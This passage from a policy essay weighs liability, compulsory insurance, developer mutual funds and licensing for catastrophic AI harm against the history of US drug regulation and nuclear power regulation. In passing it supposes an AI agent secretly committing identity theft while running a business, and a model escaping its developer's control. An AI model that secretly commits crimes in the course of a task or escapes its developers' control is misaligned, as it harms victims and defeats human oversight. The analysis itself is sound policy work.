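The firm would also lose its assets in the catastrophe itself, if the courts survived it. For a firm worth $100 billion, a 0.01% chance of that loss adds $10 million to the expected bill. So even at nine to one, the firm would expect to pay for only about a fifth of the harm.

The Court also rejected the reasoning that justifies a multiplier. Utah's judges had defended the $145 million partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one case out of 50,000. To an economist that is a good argument, since a firm that seldom pays should pay more when it does. The Court held that the argument had little to do with the couple's harm.

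The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a further obstacle. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 100 times her compensation, after her lawyer asked it to think of the other smokers in Oregon. The Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. A court can consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. In the worked example, nearly all of the $1 trillion would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

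An older case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), helps Weil. The U.S. Supreme Court let stand a jury award of $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes an illustration from *TXO* of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss. *State Farm* also left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act does little economic damage. But the gunman is reckless and does little damage, so a developer who had taken ordinary care and caused $100 million of harm would have a strong defence.

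A legislature might make large punitive awards easier to defend by setting large statutory penalties for dangerous deployments. The Court judges punitive damages partly by comparing them with the civil penalties for similar conduct, and in *State Farm* the nearest penalty was a $10,000 fine. However, a legislature willing to create such penalties could impose them before anyone is hurt.

Firms also differ in whether they could pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Any of them could survive a bill of $10.1 billion. Cohere, a much smaller developer, had annual revenue of about $100 million, so the same bill would equal about 100 years of its revenue.

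By Weil's rule of thumb, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to as large as the biggest insurable award multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could therefore cover a loss of $20 trillion, which is more than Covid-19 cost the United States, but with only ten they could cover just $200 billion. Neither amount would cover extinction, since valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80,000 trillion.

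Nobody knows how many near misses to expect. Weil sees no strong reason to think they will be rare, but accepts that if they are, governments may need to fall back on requiring advance approval, as they do for drugs.

### Must people agree on the risk first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, whereas Weil would make liability the centre of AI policy and use regulation to fill the gaps.

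Weil's best argument for liability, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that it does not require agreement about the risk. Some experts think that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon, while others think the danger is overblown. Weil argues that this disagreement paralyses regulators, who cannot set a standard or approve a product without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. A liability rule needs no such decision, because the amount a firm pays depends on the harm that occurs. Legislators who consider the danger grave can vote for strict liability, and so can those who consider it imaginary, since they would expect it to cost developers nothing. The developers, who know most about their systems, then have to pay if they have underestimated the danger.

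For harms that a firm can pay for, liability has an advantage over regulation, because a court can count the injured and add up their losses without any theory of how dangerous AI is in general. The argument is weaker for uninsurable harms, because the jury must put a figure on something that did not happen. The experts who disagreed in front of the legislature will disagree again in front of the jury, although the question may be easier because it concerns one system and one failure. But the developer decides whether to deploy long before any court case, and if it believes the risk is tiny, it expects to pay little in damages. After 300 trials of the system without incident, nobody could prove from the record that the developer was wrong.

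The two sides also differ over strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it could discourage useful innovation, since a developer would pay for all the harm its systems did while collecting only part of the benefit. They suggest further study of how best to combine strict liability with negligence. Weil would make developers pay for all the harm and use grants, prizes and tax credits to reward the benefits.

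Weil also thinks that courts examine too little of a defendant's conduct when they apply negligence. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to judge AI developers just as narrowly, asking only whether they used well-established safety methods. That would be a poor test for systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Shavell makes much the same criticism of negligence.

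Negligence liability may even discourage firms from learning about their own risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer might avoid investigating or documenting a danger because victims could later use the record as evidence against it. They suggest that a legislature could require the investigation, treat it as evidence of care, or apply strict liability to some risks. The critics and Weil largely agree on this point.

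Van der Merwe and colleagues and Weil are closer on other points than their articles' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to continue even under strong regulation, because a regulator may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence. Weil concedes that lawsuits are poorly suited to election interference and to the dangers when one developer's open release pushes its rivals to hurry. He also wants legislatures to write the new liability rules in advance, because judges would take too long.

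For firms that don't believe in the risk, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise the money to insure itself could not deploy. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. In practice it would be a form of licensing in which an underwriter, rather than an official, decides whether the product can be deployed.

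### Finding more money: insurers and rivals

An insurer risks its own money and has no reason to share a founder's optimism, so compulsory insurance is a promising answer to overconfidence if insurers are willing to sell it.

At present, hardly any AI developers are insured against catastrophes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks but did not receive its funding for this research, thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A law requiring all AI companies to hold about $100 million of general cover would change little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would buy their policies from their own subsidiaries.

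Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that none of them owns alone. He expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few would offer policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of perhaps 6% to 10% of the sum insured. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. If the developers refused, the government would threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

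In the worked example, a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm has a 0.01% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $100 million. An insurer that would pay at most $2 billion expects to lose $200,000. A premium that exactly reflected the insurer's risk would therefore charge the developer for only one five-hundredth of the expected harm.

Actual premiums would be much higher, because insurers charge heavily for uncertainty. At 6% to 10% of the coverage amount, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That price might persuade a developer to deploy less, but it would make the developer more careful only if the insurer could identify careless developers and charge them more. Trout accepts that insurers will find this hard, as the critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued from the history of cyber insurance. He replies that insurers can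 still make specific precautions a condition of cover.

Trout finds that insurers have priced the rare dangers they knew about fairly well, even with little data. Dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, brought ruinous losses and a sudden shortage of insurance. The first catastrophe from a new technology could easily be one that insurers had not considered. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually insist on capping their payouts, and that some researchers think insurers' ability to supervise customers is overstated.

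Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier firms would owe larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and revenue from AI. American states run similar arrangements for insurance companies, in which the surviving companies pay when one fails.

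This would raise far more than a $2 billion policy. Four companies with hundreds of billions of dollars each might together pay a judgment approaching $1 trillion, unless the catastrophe had also destroyed the value of their assets. But the firm that caused the disaster would lose everything it owns either way, so all the extra deterrence has to come from its rivals.

Friedman expects the rivals to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests an antitrust exemption in case such agreements would otherwise be legally doubtful. The rivals would have a motive to cooperate, but they may not be able to, because developers keep the details of their unreleased models from these same competitors. A firm that can neither see what a reckless rival is doing nor stop it would face greater liability without being able to reduce the risk that rival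 creates.

Developers might also be less careful if rivals shared the cost of their mistakes. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the rivals pay only after the firm responsible has run out of money. He hesitates because this could bankrupt a firm that was about to make an important safety discovery, and he considers alternatives such as a fixed threshold or a loan that the firm must repay. None of this helps unless a court first finds the firm liable, so if courts rarely do, rivals have little reason to fear having to pay.

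### Removing the argument about care

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt, would make that finding easier. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published it in July 2026. Under the bill, developing and releasing a frontier AI model would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, and a developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The totals for deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over 12 months.

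The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. If several of them contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then claim shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let other people run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously or by making its customers promise to pay.

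This would settle several questions that make a first case uncertain. Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they usually won't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on that ground once a dangerous object has left its hands. The bill would also spare victims from proving carelessness, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls an impossible burden when the evidence is held in the developer's laboratory. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm, which could be difficult if, for example, a criminal had used several models to plan an attack.

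The bill does nothing about a developer's ability to pay. It does not require insurance or provide a fund for harm that exceeds the developer's assets. For a company like Alphabet, strict liability could still work much as the theory predicts for damage between $1 billion and several hundred billion dollars. For a start-up, that range might be narrow or empty.

It also leaves out near misses. The $100 million accident in the worked example and the clinical trial that injured 100 people would probably both fall below the threshold. The victims could still sue under ordinary law, but they would have to meet its usual requirements for proof. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would cover smaller harms. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent might secretly commit identity theft. The developer would be liable if a human who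 did the same would be, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the theft.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would move in the opposite direction by protecting developers from some lawsuits over disasters of almost the same size, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the main conditions are that the developer did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it published safety and transparency reports. A developer that published its reports and was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability, whereas the Future of Life Institute would hold it liable even if it had been careful.

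## How did drug law move from punishing harm to approval before sale?

From 1906, officials in the United States could act only against drugs already on sale. From 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, then wait to see whether the government objected before selling it. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to wait for the government's approval. Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws soon after drug disasters, and economists have argued for fifty years about whether the 1962 law has done more harm than good.

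### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed officials to act against a drug if it was adulterated or its label was false, but it did not require manufacturers to test a drug before selling it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what happened when one company sold a drug without testing it.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had safely taken as a tablet or powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Massengill then sent out 633 shipments of the mixture under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide.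 A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have exposed the danger.

The first shipments left in early September, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of the deaths on October 14. Nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people in 15 states. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the number at 105, including 71 adults. Akst adds that the search may have saved as many as 4,000 lives, roughly the number who would have died if the recovered gallons had killed people at the same rate.

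The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false. The name "Elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

The punishment was small. The owner, Samuel Massengill, pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulteration and misbranding, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, and the company paid more than half a million dollars in claims. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* gives the fine as $26,000, the legal maximum. The notice of judgment, FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, records $9,300, perhaps because it covers only part of the case. Even the larger fine was about $250 per death, compared with nearly $5,000 per death in claims.

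Liability cost the company about twenty times as much as the criminal law did. But a larger bill might not have changed what the company did in the summer of 1937, because nobody there seems to have suspected that the solvent was dangerous. Massengill said afterwards that he could not have foreseen the deaths and felt no responsibility for them. The company was overconfident in much the same way as the AI developers that van der Merwe and colleagues worry about.

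### The right to object

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 Act for years, and the deaths hastened the passage of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Under this law, the manufacturer of a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that the drug was safe for the use proposed on its label. The FDA then had at most 180 days to refuse the application (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). If it did not, the company could start selling the drug.

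This put the law somewhere between disclosure and licensing. As with licensing, the company had to produce the evidence, and the FDA could refuse the drug if the evidence was inadequate. But once the deadline passed, the company could go ahead without approval, as under a disclosure rule, so a drug could reach the market because an official was overworked or undecided.

Even so, the law would probably have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide. Massengill would have needed evidence of safety to apply, and any serious attempt to gather it would have shown that the solvent was poisonous.

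The best-known test of the 1938 law was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. Companies sold it in Europe, but the FDA kept it off the American market. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept the deadline from expiring by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. Some American patients still took thalidomide because the company had given it to doctors for experimental use, which Peltzman notes the government regulated only lightly.

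### Approval and proof of efficacy

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He mainly argued that companies were patenting minor variations on existing drugs and using exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices, not that drugs were unsafe. Doctors believed the claims too readily, partly because their patients paid for the drugs. Peltzman doubts that Kefauver's proposals would have become law without thalidomide.

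The 1962 amendments removed the time limit, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had failed to object. They also required evidence that the drug did what the manufacturer claimed. A company now had to submit its plans for testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the tests.

| Law | What the manufacturer had to do before selling a new drug | What happened if the FDA did nothing |
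|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Avoid adulteration and false labelling | The drug went on sale and stayed there |
| 1938 Act | Submit evidence of safety and wait up to 180 days | The drug went on sale after the wait |
| 1962 amendments | Submit evidence of safety and efficacy, from tests the FDA could stop | The drug stayed off the market |

Thalidomide gave Congress a reason to act in 1962, but many of the provisions it passed came from a bill about something else. Only the rules on testing addressed how the drug had reached Americans. A requirement to prove that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide out, since it was effective as a sedative.

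### The cost of waiting

Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose chemical formula nobody had marketed before) a year in the United States. Between 1963 and 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

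He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. From the way sales varied with price, he calculated how much more buyers would have paid for new drugs than they did. For each year's new drugs, this surplus was about $52 million a year before the amendments and $10 million a year afterwards. At a 10% discount rate, losing the $42 million difference every year from then on is equivalent to losing $420 million at once.

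Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of the useless drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had kept their market share four years after their introduction, and their relative price had fallen only slightly. He concluded that the waste had been trivial, and he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

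The amendments may not have caused the whole fall in new drugs. Peltzman's model rests on 15 years of data, and research might have become less productive anyway. He checked this against Britain, which had not adopted the American law. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% shortfall his model gives for the later years. The British comparison supports a large effect, though a smaller one than he estimated. Peltzman argued that the comparison understates the effect because the law also discouraged British companies that wanted to sell in America.

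His calculation also leaves out safety, which he treated separately in a longer study. The 5% to 10% tax is an estimate of what patients lost from a rule against useless drugs, and it excludes whatever they gained from a lower risk of another thalidomide. It therefore doesn't show whether licensing is worthwhile for a product that might cause a disaster.

A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website says policymakers' reception of such studies was "exceedingly chilly". But doctors were making a similar complaint about what became known as the drug lag, the delay before American patients could get medicines already available abroad. Another article on the Cato Institute's site reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The agency approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975.

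Later research on heart drugs is a problem for Peltzman's test of waste, which assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) includes a large trial, published in 1991, which found that drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs in the belief that they helped, though they were not the drugs that Americans had waited for in the 1960s. When a patient dies of a heart attack, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the treatment contributed.

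Dale Gieringer estimated in the *Cato Journal* in 1985 that FDA delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000. These figures compare the FDA with regulators in other countries, which also required approval, so they are evidence against being slower than Europe, not against licensing itself. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Part of the harm from licensing therefore came from having too few reviewers.

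Critics still blame the 1962 law for the cost of developing drugs. An article on Econlib, an economics website, puts that cost at $2.56 billion per drug for the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars, after decades of growth at about 7.5% a year. A single change in the law seems unlikely to explain costs that were still accelerating fifty years later, though the trials the FDA requires certainly account for a large part of them.

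The case against delay is strongest when a product would save many lives and its failures would harm only the people who used it. Both are true of most medicines. If a failure could kill millions of people who never used the product, the harm from the same delay might be small compared with the harm it could prevent.

### Registering trials and reporting results

Even a strict licensing system can leave the public poorly informed. The FDA sees the evidence in a company's application, but doctors and researchers may see only the trials that someone chose to publish. American law therefore also has a pre-harm transparency rule for drugs. A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers describe a trial and say what it will measure. A 2007 law requires many of these researchers to post their results there within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

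Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes. With the usual statistical test, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck. If the researchers haven't said in advance which outcome matters, they can present the lucky one as the purpose of the trial.

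Kaplan and Irvin looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported about as many successes as their predecessors. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials had compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but the share using a placebo had barely changed. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add.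 Since every later trial registered and no earlier one did, they also couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and they accept that they have not shown cause. The 12 trials with other positive results still make it likely that registration explains part of the fall.

Compliance with the duty to post results has been much worse. The government took until 2017 to bring detailed rules into force, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement since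 July 2018 and no sign that regulators had enforced the law, although the FDA could fine an offender more than $10,000 a day. In theory, fines at that rate for the 1,523 trials without results would have totalled over $15 million a day.

The latest figures are a little better. According to FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that the rules very probably cover have no results on the registry, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data, though the trials in the two analyses were selected differently. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders covering over 3,000 trials.

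The FDA has rarely gone beyond preliminary warnings. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 of them since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. In July 2026 the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no penalties for any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. When a campaign group petitioned for more enforcement, the FDA (2024) agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but would not commit to imposing fines, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains.

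Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when the reminders went out, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion over who is responsible. The 2019 data partly support them. Sponsors with the most trials on the registry were far more likely to report than those with the fewest, which suggests that routine and staffing matter a lot. But overdue company trials were more likely to stay unreported than overdue university or government trials. Some of those companies may have closed, and others may have had results they wanted to hide.

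Reminders may be enough for a sponsor that has forgotten to report, but they do little about one that is hiding a bad result, whose information doctors need most. In Shavell's terms, such a sponsor has so far had almost no chance of having to pay.

Medical journals enforced trial registration better than the FDA did. In the early 2000s, major journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, so researchers who ignored the rule immediately lost the chance to publish in them. A similar incentive may explain why companies usually finish the studies that the FDA requires, or that they promise, when it approves a drug. They have a product on sale and will need the FDA's cooperation again. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, says that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs.

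### Lessons for other technologies

Drug licensing works as well as it does partly because drugs are easy to test. The pill in the trial is chemically the same as the pill in the pharmacy. The manufacturer also has to name the disease the pill treats, so the FDA knows what to measure and how much risk to accept. For example, it can accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

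Companies can also try a drug on a few people before giving it to many. Half of the trials that DeVito and colleagues examined had 57 participants or fewer. If none of 57 patients has a serious reaction, the risk could still be about 5% by the rule of three, so companies need larger trials before sale and doctors have to watch for rare reactions afterwards. Testing in stages is acceptable because a bad reaction in one volunteer does not spread to everyone else, as an engineered virus could. Staged testing is also less useful for a new nuclear reactor, because a few safe weeks provide little evidence about the risk of a rare meltdown.

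General-purpose AI models lack some of these features too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, contrast them with AI systems built for a specific task, such as assessing job applicants. A regulator can test a hiring system against its purpose, much as the FDA tests a drug. A general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. A developer can release it to a small group first, but a single malicious user might still cause a catastrophe.

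Kierans and colleagues also point out that some risks arise during development, for example if someone steals a model or it escapes its developer's control. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent either. The FDA's power over human trials is the part of the 1962 law that fits this problem best, because officials can use it before there is a product to approve.

Other parts of drug law are easier to copy. A legislature could require developers of any dangerous technology to submit safety evidence and then wait a fixed time for objections, as drug companies did from 1938. This would need officials who can understand the evidence, but not a series of trials on volunteers. Companies could also register their safety tests in advance, stating what they will measure and what result would count as a failure, so that they could not quietly drop the tests that went badly. The record of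 ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that companies should have to file the results before they get something they want, such as permission to launch their next product.

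## How was nuclear power regulated before its first major accident?

American nuclear power stations needed licences from the start, whereas drug law acquired its licensing system after people had died. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors for the first time, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The first major accident at an American nuclear power station came 25 years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Legislators can therefore set up licensing without waiting for a catastrophe, though the accident showed that a regulator may still learn little from the companies it has licensed.

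### Why the state did not wait for harm

The government had developed nuclear technology in secret during the Second World War and still owned all of it in 1954, when Congress decided on what terms to let companies in. Setting those terms did not take an existing freedom away from anyone. Liability also looked weak on three of Shavell's four factors before anyone had built a commercial reactor. Government scientists understood the hazards better than any electricity company did. A large release of radiation could do far more damage than a utility could pay for, and some victims would develop cancer decades later with no way of proving the cause.

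A company had to satisfy the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that its plant would adequately protect public health and safety, first to get a permit to build it and some years later to get a licence to operate it. The company's engineers calculated whether the safety systems could handle assumed failures, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. A committee of outside experts reviewed every application. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work, because Congress no longer wanted one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

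President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate Three Mile Island, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticises how licensing worked in practice. The full safety review took place at the second stage of licensing, when the company had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave officials a reason not to order major changes. Applicants had to analyse accidents in which one thing failed, but not accidents in which two things failed independently.

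The NRC also concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island did not have this label, because a second valve behind it could block the leak. The second valve did not have the label either, because the relief valve was in front of it.

Applicants had to prove their case, but only about the accidents that officials had thought to ask about. A 1974 study for the AEC had found that small leaks of cooling water were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks on which licensing concentrated, and could end just as badly. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected, since American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years. Even a clean record over that period was compatible with a risk of up to about 0.75% per reactor per year, by the rule of three.

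In 1989 the NRC changed the procedure so that a company could apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant, which moves the main safety review ahead of most of the spending. Recent reforms have mostly been about speed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 both kept the licence requirement. The Act directed the agency to license reactors without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The order directed it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026.

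### The Price-Anderson Act

Licensing did not settle who would pay if an approved reactor failed. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers were offering about $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the estimated property damage alone, and companies were unwilling to build reactors with so little insurance. That September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million per accident. The government would pay up to $500 million beyond what insurance covered.

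Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's part. If the damage exceeds the insurance on the reactor that failed, the owners of all large reactors owe equal shares of the excess (Congressional Research Service, 2025). These shares are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

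| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides should pay | Not fixed |

The first three layers total just over $16 billion. The Act would have expired at the end of 2025, but Congress extended it to December 31, 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

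Critics call the cap a subsidy for risk, since an owner pays nothing towards harm above the limit. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability doesn't limit the damage. If an accident did $97 billion of harm, roughly the figure a Japanese court later put on Fukushima, about $81 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the cap would be worth about $810,000 a year to each reactor's owner. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $8.1 million. The average liability premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million, so the subsidy could be smaller than the premium or several times larger, depending on a probability that nobody knows well.

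Defenders reply that the public gets something in return. *Senate Report 109-99* describes the Act as an exchange, in which owners must carry as much insurance as the market will sell and share the cost of one another's accidents. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, adds that victims get their money sooner because a single federal court hears all the claims, and that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. Removing the cap would change little for a utility worth $5 billion, because it couldn't pay more than it owned, so its victims are better off with the $16 billion.

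This arrangement handles compensation well but deterrence less well. If a reactor did $15.5 billion of damage, its owner would pay about $158 million in retrospective premiums, and so would the owner of a blameless reactor a thousand miles away. A company with twenty reactors would owe about $3.2 billion wherever the accident happened, even if it could afford ten times that. The insurers' premiums do not make up for this weakness. They average $1.5 million a year for a site with $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the sum insured, compared with the 6% to 10% that Trout expects for AI catastrophes.

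Liability was a small part of the cost of the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available, so owners of other reactors paid nothing. The Kemeny Commission estimated the total cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, most of it for replacement electricity. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, already had a strong financial reason to avoid damaging its reactor, but it had not received a warning that other people had been trying to give for more than a year.

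### The valve at Davis-Besse

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had. Water escaped for more than two hours. Misled by one gauge, the operators thought the system was too full and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the core melted, though very little radioactive iodine escaped.

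Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators apparently relied on the same gauge and interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes someone closed the second valve. Engineers use the term "precursor" for a near miss or small failure like this one that shows how a larger accident could happen.

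Several people recognized the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that a previous event might well have damaged the fuel if it had happened at full power, and asked for clearer instructions to operators. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent the manufacturer a similar analysis that April and waited nine months for a reply. One NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest the agency, then went directly to two of the commissioners and met with them a week before the accident.

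Nobody passed the warning on to the utilities, although utilities already had to report important events to the NRC. The agency investigated the Davis-Besse incident, but its staff had no systematic way of reviewing the reports they received. The NRC published a description of the incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and left out that operators had interrupted the cooling. Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it had supplied.

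A rule requiring the manufacturer to warn every customer, and to say what the operators had done wrong, would plausibly have prevented the accident. The Kemeny Commission thought the senior engineer's warning could have done so if anyone had heeded it. But staff at Three Mile Island might not have acted on a warning in time. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants, which could then wait months for attention in the training department.

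The department held one two-hour class a year on incidents elsewhere. A relief valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island a year earlier, and the company had responded by installing the misleading light.

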